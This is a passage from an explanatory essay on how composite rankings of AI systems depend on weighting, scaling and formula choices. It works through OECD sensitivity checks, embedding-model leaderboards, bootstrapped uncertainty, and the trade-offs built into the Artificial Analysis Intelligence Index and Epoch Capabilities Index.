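A keeps its rank under either change alone but loses it when both are made. The reader might reject this combination because of the zeros on the baseline scale. Some combinations don't work at all. For example, a geometric mean can't use z-scores because they are negative for systems below the average.

The OECD recommends varying all the choices at once. The evaluator runs the ranking many times, each time choosing at random which indicator to omit, how to fill in missing data, and which scaling, weights and formula to use. After recording every country's rank in each run, the evaluator reports the range of each country's ranks and estimates how much of the variation each choice causes. These estimates show which choices most need a stronger justification.

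In the OECD's worked example, an index of technological achievement, changing only the formula changes which country ranks first. With equal weights throughout, Finland leads under a weighted average but not under two other formulas. The last row gives Spearman's rank correlation, the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks, calculated over all 23 countries.

| | Weighted average | Geometric mean | Pairwise voting rule |
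|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sweden | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 9 |
| Belgium | 14 | 9 | 17 |
| Correlation with the weighted average | 1 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

A reader who saw only the correlation of 0.94 could miss that Finland falls from first to third under the voting rule. The OECD also suggests reporting the average number of places by which countries move, but that figure, 1.7 for the voting rule, doesn't show the change of winner either.

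### Fifteen ranking schemes for embedding models

*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (May 2026) compares 15 schemes for ranking text embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. It uses results from the large leaderboard of MTEB, a public benchmark for these models, and treats each dataset as a criterion. The schemes combine five ranking methods (a weighted sum, TOPSIS, VIKOR and two versions of PROMETHEE II) with three sets of weights (equal weights, MEREC weights and CRITIC weights).

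They measured the robustness of each model's position in two ways:

- **Across schemes:** the variance of the model's rank over the 15 schemes, with the datasets fixed.
- **Across datasets:** the variance of its rank over different selections of datasets, with the scheme fixed. To make a selection, they grouped datasets whose results had a correlation above 0.9 and picked one at random from each group.

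They examined nine tasks in English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish. For each task, the table lists one of the models they named as most robust.

| Task | Model | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | All five |
| Deciding how two texts are related | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | All five |
| Retrieval | bilingual-embedding-large | All five |
| Finding translated sentences | bge-m3 | All five |
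| Similarity of meaning | Octen-Embedding-8B | All five |
| Clustering | llama-embed-nemotron-8b | All five |
| Reordering search results | Octen-Embedding-8B | English, French |
| | llama-embed-nemotron-8b | German, Hindi |
| Assigning several labels | KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B | All but Hindi |
| Reordering by instruction | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | English |

llama-embed-nemotron-8b was the only model among the most consistent across tasks in all five languages. In English, it ranked in the top ten in eight of the nine tasks under most weighting schemes, but in only five with MEREC weights. Qwen3-Embedding-8B dropped from six top-ten rankings to two or three when MEREC weights were used. The weighting method mattered a good deal even though every scheme used the same results.

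Some of the paper's robustness labels are too strong. The paper calls bge-m3 fully robust at finding translations in all five languages, but its detailed results describe substantial variation across schemes in German and Spanish. Of the 39 combinations of task and language with any data, 11 have only one dataset, so there is nothing to combine and every scheme gives the same ranking.

None of the weights in the 15 schemes comes from a user's priorities, and all the criteria for a task measure performance at that task. A buyer who also cares about speed or memory use would face sharper trade-offs, which the researchers leave to future work.

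### Adding and removing systems

If the scale depends on which systems are present, a reader can test the ranking by removing each system in turn and recalculating. On the baseline scale, removing A, B or C never changes the order of the other two, but adding the dominated system D from the section on scaling puts B ahead of A. The test should therefore also add plausible new systems, especially one that is worse or much more expensive than any on the list. A weighted sum with fixed goalposts doesn't need this test.

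### Separating choices from sampling error

All of these checks treat 90% accuracy and 70% refusals as exact. To see how much the choice of questions affects the results, an evaluator can bootstrap the test. This means randomly drawing the same number of questions from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the composite, thousands of times. Each draw should use the same questions for every system, so that an easy set helps them all.

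Suppose the evaluator tested each system in the baseline on 200 accuracy questions and 200 harmful requests. If costs and the ends of the scale are fixed and the systems' errors are unrelated, A's lead of 0.067 over B has a standard error of about 0.068. A 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.07 to 0.20, and B would come out ahead in about one resample in six. With 2,000 of each, the interval shrinks to between 0.02 and 0.11. More testing can therefore establish that A leads at equal weights, but B would still lead for a buyer who puts a weight of 0.5 on refusals.

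Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance*, offer a way to test composites for statistical significance:

1. For each metric, subtract the mean over all systems and questions, then divide by the standard deviation.
2. Reverse the sign of metrics where lower is better.
3. Average the metrics for each question, so that every system has one composite value per question.
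4. Compare systems by their differences on the same questions, and correct for the number of comparisons.

Step 3 requires every metric to apply to every question. In the running example, accuracy and refusals come from different prompts, so an evaluator would have to test each metric separately and combine the p-values. Ackerman and colleagues combine p-values across datasets with a harmonic mean. When they compare all pairs, they use two-sided tests, so a significant combined result doesn't by itself show which system is better overall.

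One study compared 15 code-completion models in four programming languages and found a significant difference between every pair, but the order still depended on the formula. Stable Code 3B came fourth on the study's standardised composite but sixth on a plain average of the same results, behind two Granite models. A significant difference under one formula is unlikely to be due to chance, but another formula can still reverse it.

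Ackerman and colleagues also compared their rankings with those of TOPSIS. The orders were identical for three languages, but for C# three pairs of neighbours swapped places. They regard this as strong support for their method, but most formulas would probably give similar rankings here because all three metrics measure how closely the generated code matches the correct code. They did not test how other weights would affect the comparison.

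Huang deals with both kinds of uncertainty on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 software projects. The leaderboard ranks agents by the share of problems they solve, so projects with more problems count more. Huang instead gave every project equal weight and compared the top ten agents in pairs. One agent counted as better than another only if the gap between them was at least two percentage points and its 95% interval excluded zero.

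| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| One agent is better, and the choice of weights doesn't matter much | 5 |
| The result depends on the weights | 1 |
| The gap is too small or too uncertain | 39 |

With 45 comparisons, some gaps will look convincing by chance. When Huang widened the intervals to cover all the pairs together, no gap could be distinguished from zero.

Weighting the projects equally reversed the order of two agents. The agent with the lower raw score, 78.8% against 79.2%, led by 78.0% to 76.8% on the equal-project score. But the intervals for those two equal-project scores were each about 15 points wide, and the data can't separate the agents under either set of weights. The reversal therefore doesn't show that the choice of weights decides the winner.

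Sampling error can make a ranking look more sensitive than it is. In a simulation where one agent was truly better throughout, a rule based only on estimated movements wrongly called the result sensitive in 47 of 300 runs. A rule that also required the movement to exceed its sampling error identified the stable winner in 99.7% of the 300 runs. An evaluator should repeat the earlier checks on each resample and count how often the winner changes.

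The choice of judge is a separate source of uncertainty that adding more questions won't remove. When *FinTrace* replaced the language model that grades six of the metrics, the second- and third-place models swapped places, as did the ninth and tenth. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.949, lower than for any change the paper made to how the metrics were combined.

### The decision-making paradox

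If methods disagree, someone has to choose among them. Triantaphyllou and Mann pointed out in 1989 that this is itself a decision with several criteria, and called the resulting difficulty a decision-making paradox. They judged four methods, namely the weighted sum, the weighted product and two versions of AHP, by two standards:

- When all the criteria share one unit, the method should agree with a weighted sum.
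- When a losing option gets worse, the winner should stay the same.

Each of the four methods was then used to decide which of the four was best. Each one recommended one of the other three, so switching to the recommended method only led to a recommendation to switch again.

The paradox is an obstacle to finding one method that is best for every decision, but it is less of a problem for a particular buyer. The first standard makes sense if every column is in dollars, but it is little help in combining accuracy with refusals. A buyer can settle that by deciding whether a lower price can ever make up for a poor refusal rate and, if so, how much lower the price must be. The buyer can then rule out some formulas without scoring them.

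### Averaging the rankings of several methods

A common way to avoid choosing one method is to run several and average the ranks. The table shows the result for the running example, with equal weights. TOPSIS uses min-max scaling, VIKOR gives equal weight to the total and the worst shortfall, and PROMETHEE II uses the first set of thresholds from the previous section.

| Method | Order of A, B and C | Order after adding D |
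|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, baseline scale | A, B, C | B, A, C, D |
| TOPSIS | B, A, C | B, C, A, D |
| VIKOR | B, A, C | B, C, A, D |
| PROMETHEE II | A, B, C | B, A, C, D |
| Average rank of A | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Average rank of B | 1.5 | 1 |

A and B tie on average rank, and the choice of methods can decide which one wins, so averaging doesn't avoid the choice it was supposed to avoid. If TOPSIS uses vector normalisation, it ranks A first, and A has the better (lower) average rank, 1.25 to 1.75. If a geometric mean on the baseline scale replaces PROMETHEE II, B has the better average rank, 1.25 to 1.875. A set of methods can also include what is effectively the same method twice without anyone noticing, because PROMETHEE II with full-range thresholds always gives the same order as the weighted average.

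Adding D makes all four methods rank B first, although A and B haven't changed. The methods agree because they share a weakness. Each compares a system with the others on the list, so averaging their results can't remove the error.

The case for averaging the rankings from several methods resembles Condorcet's case for majority voting, but ranking methods don't meet his assumptions. As the OECD explains it, Condorcet assumed that voters don't influence each other and that each is more likely than not to pick the best candidate, so the majority is probably right. Ranking methods all process the same matrix, often with the same scale and weights, and they disagree because they differ in how far a good score on one metric can make up for a bad score on another. Without the buyer's preferences, there is no true ranking for them to estimate.

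Averaging the ranks from several methods also loses the trade-off rates. With a weighted sum, a buyer can calculate how many cents a one-point change in refusals is worth. An average of ranks gives no such rate, because a small improvement changes nothing until one of the methods reverses the order of two options, and then the average jumps.

*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* uses its 15 schemes only as stress tests and allows researchers to keep reporting a plain average beside the results. For A, B and C, a publisher could likewise print the weighted average on the baseline scale and add that B wins if the weight on refusals is between 0.4 and 0.6, and C wins if it is higher. It could also note that B ranks first under VIKOR and min-max TOPSIS at equal weights. A buyer can act on this information more easily than on a tie at 1.5.

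## Reading the trade-offs in two published AI indices

Readers can't rerun a published index with other choices without the decision matrix, but they can still work out many of its trade-offs from the formula. Two well-known AI indices are good practice because they are based on different ideas. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a firm that tests AI models, is a weighted average of test results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates a single ability that Epoch assumes underlies the results.

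It helps to check the index version before doing arithmetic with the scores. Artificial Analysis released four versions in September 2026 alone, and v5.0.1 has been current since November. Epoch refits its whole index as new results arrive, so an ECI value should be reported with its date.

### What one index point costs

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in four categories weighted 25% each (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Each result is expressed as a share between 0 and 1, and the index is 100 times the weighted average. A component with weight w therefore has to improve by 1/w percentage points to raise the index by one point.

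| Component | What it tests | Weight | Gain worth one index point | Same gain in tasks or questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | 133 Elo points | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | 15% | 6.7 percentage points | About 9 of 132 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific computing | 15% | 6.7 percentage points | About 5 of 70 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software and system administration | 10% | 10 percentage points | About 7 of 66 |
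| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | 10 percentage points | 4 of 40 |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% | 10 percentage points | 100 of 1,000 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 10% | 10 percentage points | 300 of 3,000 |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | Guessing instead of declining | 5% | 20 percentage points lower | Depends on accuracy |
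| AutomationBench-AA | Work across business apps | 5% | 20 percentage points | About 131 of 657 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | 20 percentage points | 20 of 100 |

Four physics problems carry as much weight as 300 factual questions, and 60% of the weight goes to five evaluations in which a model works through a long task with software tools. A buyer who wants a system to answer customers' factual questions may find this weighting odd.

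Small tests also make the total noisier. For a model that solves about 60% of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, the choice of tasks alone could give a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points on that test, or 0.9 points on the index. Artificial Analysis announces its headline scores as whole numbers without an interval, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its results are Elo ratings. The index converts them with

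clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000),

where "clamp" means that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. Ratings of 500 and 2,500 are thus fixed goalposts. The 2,000 points between them are worth 15 index points, which gives 133 Elo for each. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a lead of that size wins about 68% of head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000 and freezes each model's rating in the index when adding it, so a later entrant can't reverse the order of two older models.

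### A large gap with a small effect

The hallucination rate is the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than, for example, refusals to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate is 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the model covered in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

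That 48-point gap is worth 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 index points, so a 24-point advantage in accuracy would cancel it. Astra ranks above Carbon overall, about 62 to 60, although it guesses wrongly far more often when it doesn't have the right answer.

The two models would tie if the weight on avoiding hallucinations rose from 5% to about 9% and the other weights shrank in proportion. Any higher weight would reverse their order. Because the published scores are rounded, the actual tie could be anywhere from 7% to 11%. A law firm that has to check every citation could easily want a higher weight than that.

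The 5% weight still discourages careless guessing. If a model answers half of the 3,000 questions correctly and declines the rest, one more correct answer adds 10/3,000 = 0.0033 index points. One wrong answer raises the hallucination rate by 1/1,500, which lowers the index by 5/1,500 = 0.0033 points. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. If the model already answers 80% correctly, only 600 questions remain, so a wrong answer subtracts 0.0083 points and a guess needs a 71% chance of being right to break even.

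### Zeros inside an average

Some evaluations apply hard limits to individual tasks. In AutomationBench-AA, each task has objectives and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the model must not break. A model that breaks even one guardrail scores 0 on the task, however many objectives it completed. FrontierCode 2.0 also gives 0 to any attempt that fails a blocking check, a requirement that the software's maintainers would insist on before accepting the change.

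These limits apply to individual tasks rather than whole models. The index averages the zeros with everything else, so good results elsewhere can still compensate for them. A model that broke a guardrail on one task in five and did the others perfectly would score 80% on AutomationBench-AA. It would lose one index point compared with a perfect result, and could recover that point by solving four more physics problems.

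The 80% is also ambiguous, because another model could get the same score by never breaking a guardrail and completing 80% of the objectives in each task. A company whose agents can delete customer records should ask for the violation rate itself and set a limit on it.

### What a new version changes

The scores of three models show how much the index version can matter. The first score in the table comes from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the second row comes from its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and the GPT scores and Argon's 50 in the third row come from its announcement of version 5 (2026).

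| Version and date | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1, 3 September 2026 | 61 | – | – |
| 4.3.2, 30 September 2026 | 53 | 53 | 52 |
| 5.0, 27 October 2026 | 57 | 50 | 55 |

Version 5 of the index moved 40% of the weight to three new evaluations and revised two others that carry another 25%, leaving only 35% of the index unchanged. With this change, Argon went from one point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol to five points behind, and the best model's lead over the best open-weight model (including those with weights due for release) grew from 3 points to 12. GPT-6 Astra also seems to get worse and then partly recover within two months.

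Removing easy questions can have the same effect as raising a test's weight. Version 5 counts only 40 of the 70 CritPt questions, leaving out 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both solve the other 30, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 78%. Removing those questions would then widen the gap from about 6 points to 11, the same effect as raising the full test's weight from 10% to 17.5%.

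Such changes are reasonable, because an index that never changed its tests would soon give all the best models nearly the same score. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated science test, when it announced version 4.2. The firm had held back earlier updates to keep the index stable while several important models came out.

Revising the Artificial Analysis index breaks its time series. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress since 2023, switched to ECI in November 2026 because version 5 of the index had re-scored only the newest models. Artificial Analysis now has a separate Progress Index for comparing models released years apart. Like ECI, it uses item response theory.

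### An ability inferred from many tests

Item response theory comes from education, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. In ECI, the models are the students and the benchmarks are the exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, starts from a simple assumption: a model's score rises roughly in line with its capability, unless the benchmark is so hard or so easy that the model gets 0% or 100%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now uses a smooth S-shaped curve:

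expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise near that difficulty. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch's software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores, so nobody sets weights by hand.

ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty (D) of 145.4 and a slope (α) of 0.21. GPT-5 has an ECI (C) of 150, so α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966 and the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.966)) = 72%. WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08.

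| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

One ECI point therefore corresponds to a different change in test score depending on the benchmark and the model's current score. Near a score of 50%, it corresponds to about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. Near 0% or 100%, it corresponds to almost no change on either.

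The formula depends only on α(C − D), so adding 100 to every capability C and difficulty D wouldn't change its predictions. Neither would doubling every C and D and halving every slope α. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like Celsius, the scale has no true zero, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Differences between scores are easier to interpret, but they depend on the choice of curve. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When the index was new, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Epoch AI found that leading reasoning models had gained 14 ECI points a year, which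 at the early rate corresponds to about a sevenfold increase in time horizon every year. A reader could therefore call the same progress linear in ECI points or exponential in time horizon.

The spacing between scores can also change while the ranking stays the same. Zhu (2026) built a similar scale in *The Price of Intelligence* to track the price of AI at constant quality. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination (questions that may have leaked into training data) barely changed the ranking of models, with an agreement of 0.998, but it changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year. That is large compared with the main estimate, a fall of 0.73 log points a year, which means prices roughly halved each year.

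### Missing scores and influential benchmarks

Artificial Analysis runs the evaluations itself, so it can test every model on the same set. Epoch combines its own results with those from developers and other leaderboards, and most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks. Epoch fits its index to the available scores without filling in the missing ones, and accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark.

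Suppose one model's only score is 59% on WeirdML and another's is 72% on ARC-AGI. A plain average of the available scores would put the second model 13 points ahead, but the formula gives both an ECI of 150. Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% to list a model.

This correction assumes that bad scores are no more likely to be missing than good ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering results. Its own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce the problem because they include bad results as well as good ones.

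Some scores affect a model's estimate much more than others. One extra ECI point raises the expected score p by about αp(1 − p). Epoch assumes that actual scores vary around p with a variance of 4σ²p(1 − p), where σ measures how noisy the benchmark is. Squaring the first expression and dividing by the second gives a score's approximate influence:

α²p(1 − p) / (4σ²).

A benchmark's influence is greatest at p = 50% and falls to about a fifth of that at 95%. It also rises with the square of the slope. For a model near ECI 145, ARC-AGI would have about seven times as much influence as WeirdML if both were equally noisy. Epoch's guide describes harder benchmarks as more informative, which is true for the leading models, but an easier test provides more information about a weak model that gets almost nothing right on a hard one.

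ECI's statistical fit in effect assigns a weight to each benchmark. Unlike CRITIC, the fit tends to give little weight to a benchmark that disagrees with the rest, because its curve will look flat or its scores noisy. If a user cares about an unusual skill, the test of that skill may hardly count.

### A sum of parts or a common cause

A developer might train a model specifically for one test and raise its score on that test by 20 points without improving anything else. If the test has 10% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index, the model's total rises by 2 points. That total is correct by definition, because the index is the weighted sum of its test scores. There is no separate "true" value that the formula has missed, though a reader can object to the weights or to the test.

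Under ECI, the same gain would wrongly count as evidence that the model had become more capable in general. Because ECI is meant to estimate general capability, it can be wrong in more ways than an average can. It can also be tested, since a good estimate should predict scores on benchmarks the model hasn't been run on.

A single score often isn't enough to choose a model for a particular task. An older dataset from Epoch AI contains three models with almost identical ECIs, between 138.57 and 138.59. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73%, o3-mini 64%, and Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning 40%. The index wouldn't help a maths teacher choose among them.

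Epoch found that, after general capability, the most important dimension in benchmark scores separates models that are good at working as agents but weaker at maths and vision from those with the reverse profile. Epoch nicknamed this dimension "Claudiness".

In 2026, other researchers extended ECI to four abilities and added groups of people as test-takers. They named the abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Most people find puzzles like ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so a single scale cannot rank people and AI models correctly on both. The four-ability model predicted held-out scores much better than a one-dimensional model. In its results, the leading AI models scored above every human group on science but below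 human experts on fluid intelligence.

The data were barely enough to support it, though. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The final version also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one on each benchmark. A version that required all the abilities at once didn't produce a stable answer.

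I think this is good evidence that one dimension is too few, especially for comparing AI with people, but much weaker evidence that these four dimensions are the right ones.

### Turning the numbers back into results

An Artificial Analysis score of 58 makes sense only alongside its component scores. In the version 5 announcement, Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 but came first on only three of the nine evaluations. A single component can also combine different abilities. Opus beat GPT-6 Astra on HLE-Diamond by 68% to 64% entirely because it did better on knowledge questions (58% to 50%), as both scored 78% on reasoning. Readers who have the component scores can apply other weights. Artificial Analysis does something similar in its indices for law, finance, medicine and other fields, which reuse many of the same tests.

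The equivalent step for ECI is to put the value back into the formula to get expected scores on familiar benchmarks. Epoch also publishes separate values for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 in maths and 155 overall does as well on maths benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

ECI values come with 90% intervals, which the Artificial Analysis headline scores lack. These are examples from Epoch AI:

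| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

The data separate o3 from o1 fairly clearly, but they don't separate Gemini from either. Epoch's current method gives 90% credible intervals, so a model's ECI has a 90% probability of lying inside its interval, given the data and Epoch's assumptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch fixes their values, so every other interval describes a position relative to those two.

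The intervals don't account for the chance that a single dimension is the wrong model, or for later changes to the data and method. The older Epoch dataset lists o3 on its high setting at 144.3, below the whole interval in the table. Anyone comparing two ECI values should take them from the same release.

### Cost and safety stay outside

Neither index includes price. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model the top score in November 2026, 65, and separately lists its cost of $26.54 and time of 44 minutes per task. When version 5 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04 per task and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27. Choosing Opus meant paying about $3 more per task for each extra index point. Even with a better estimate of capability, a buyer would still have to judge whether that is worthwhile.

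Adding a safety test to ECI wouldn't answer it either. Epoch's method allows only positive slopes, so expected scores must rise with capability. In the running example, the more accurate systems refuse fewer harmful requests. If that pattern held across many models, the closest fit would be a noisy, almost flat curve, and the refusal test would have almost no influence. If Epoch allowed negative slopes, refusing harmful requests would lower a model's estimated capability, much as it lowered the score in the first principal component.

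That is acceptable in a measure of what models can do, but the teenagers' helpline would have to screen models for safety and cost before using either index to choose among the rest.
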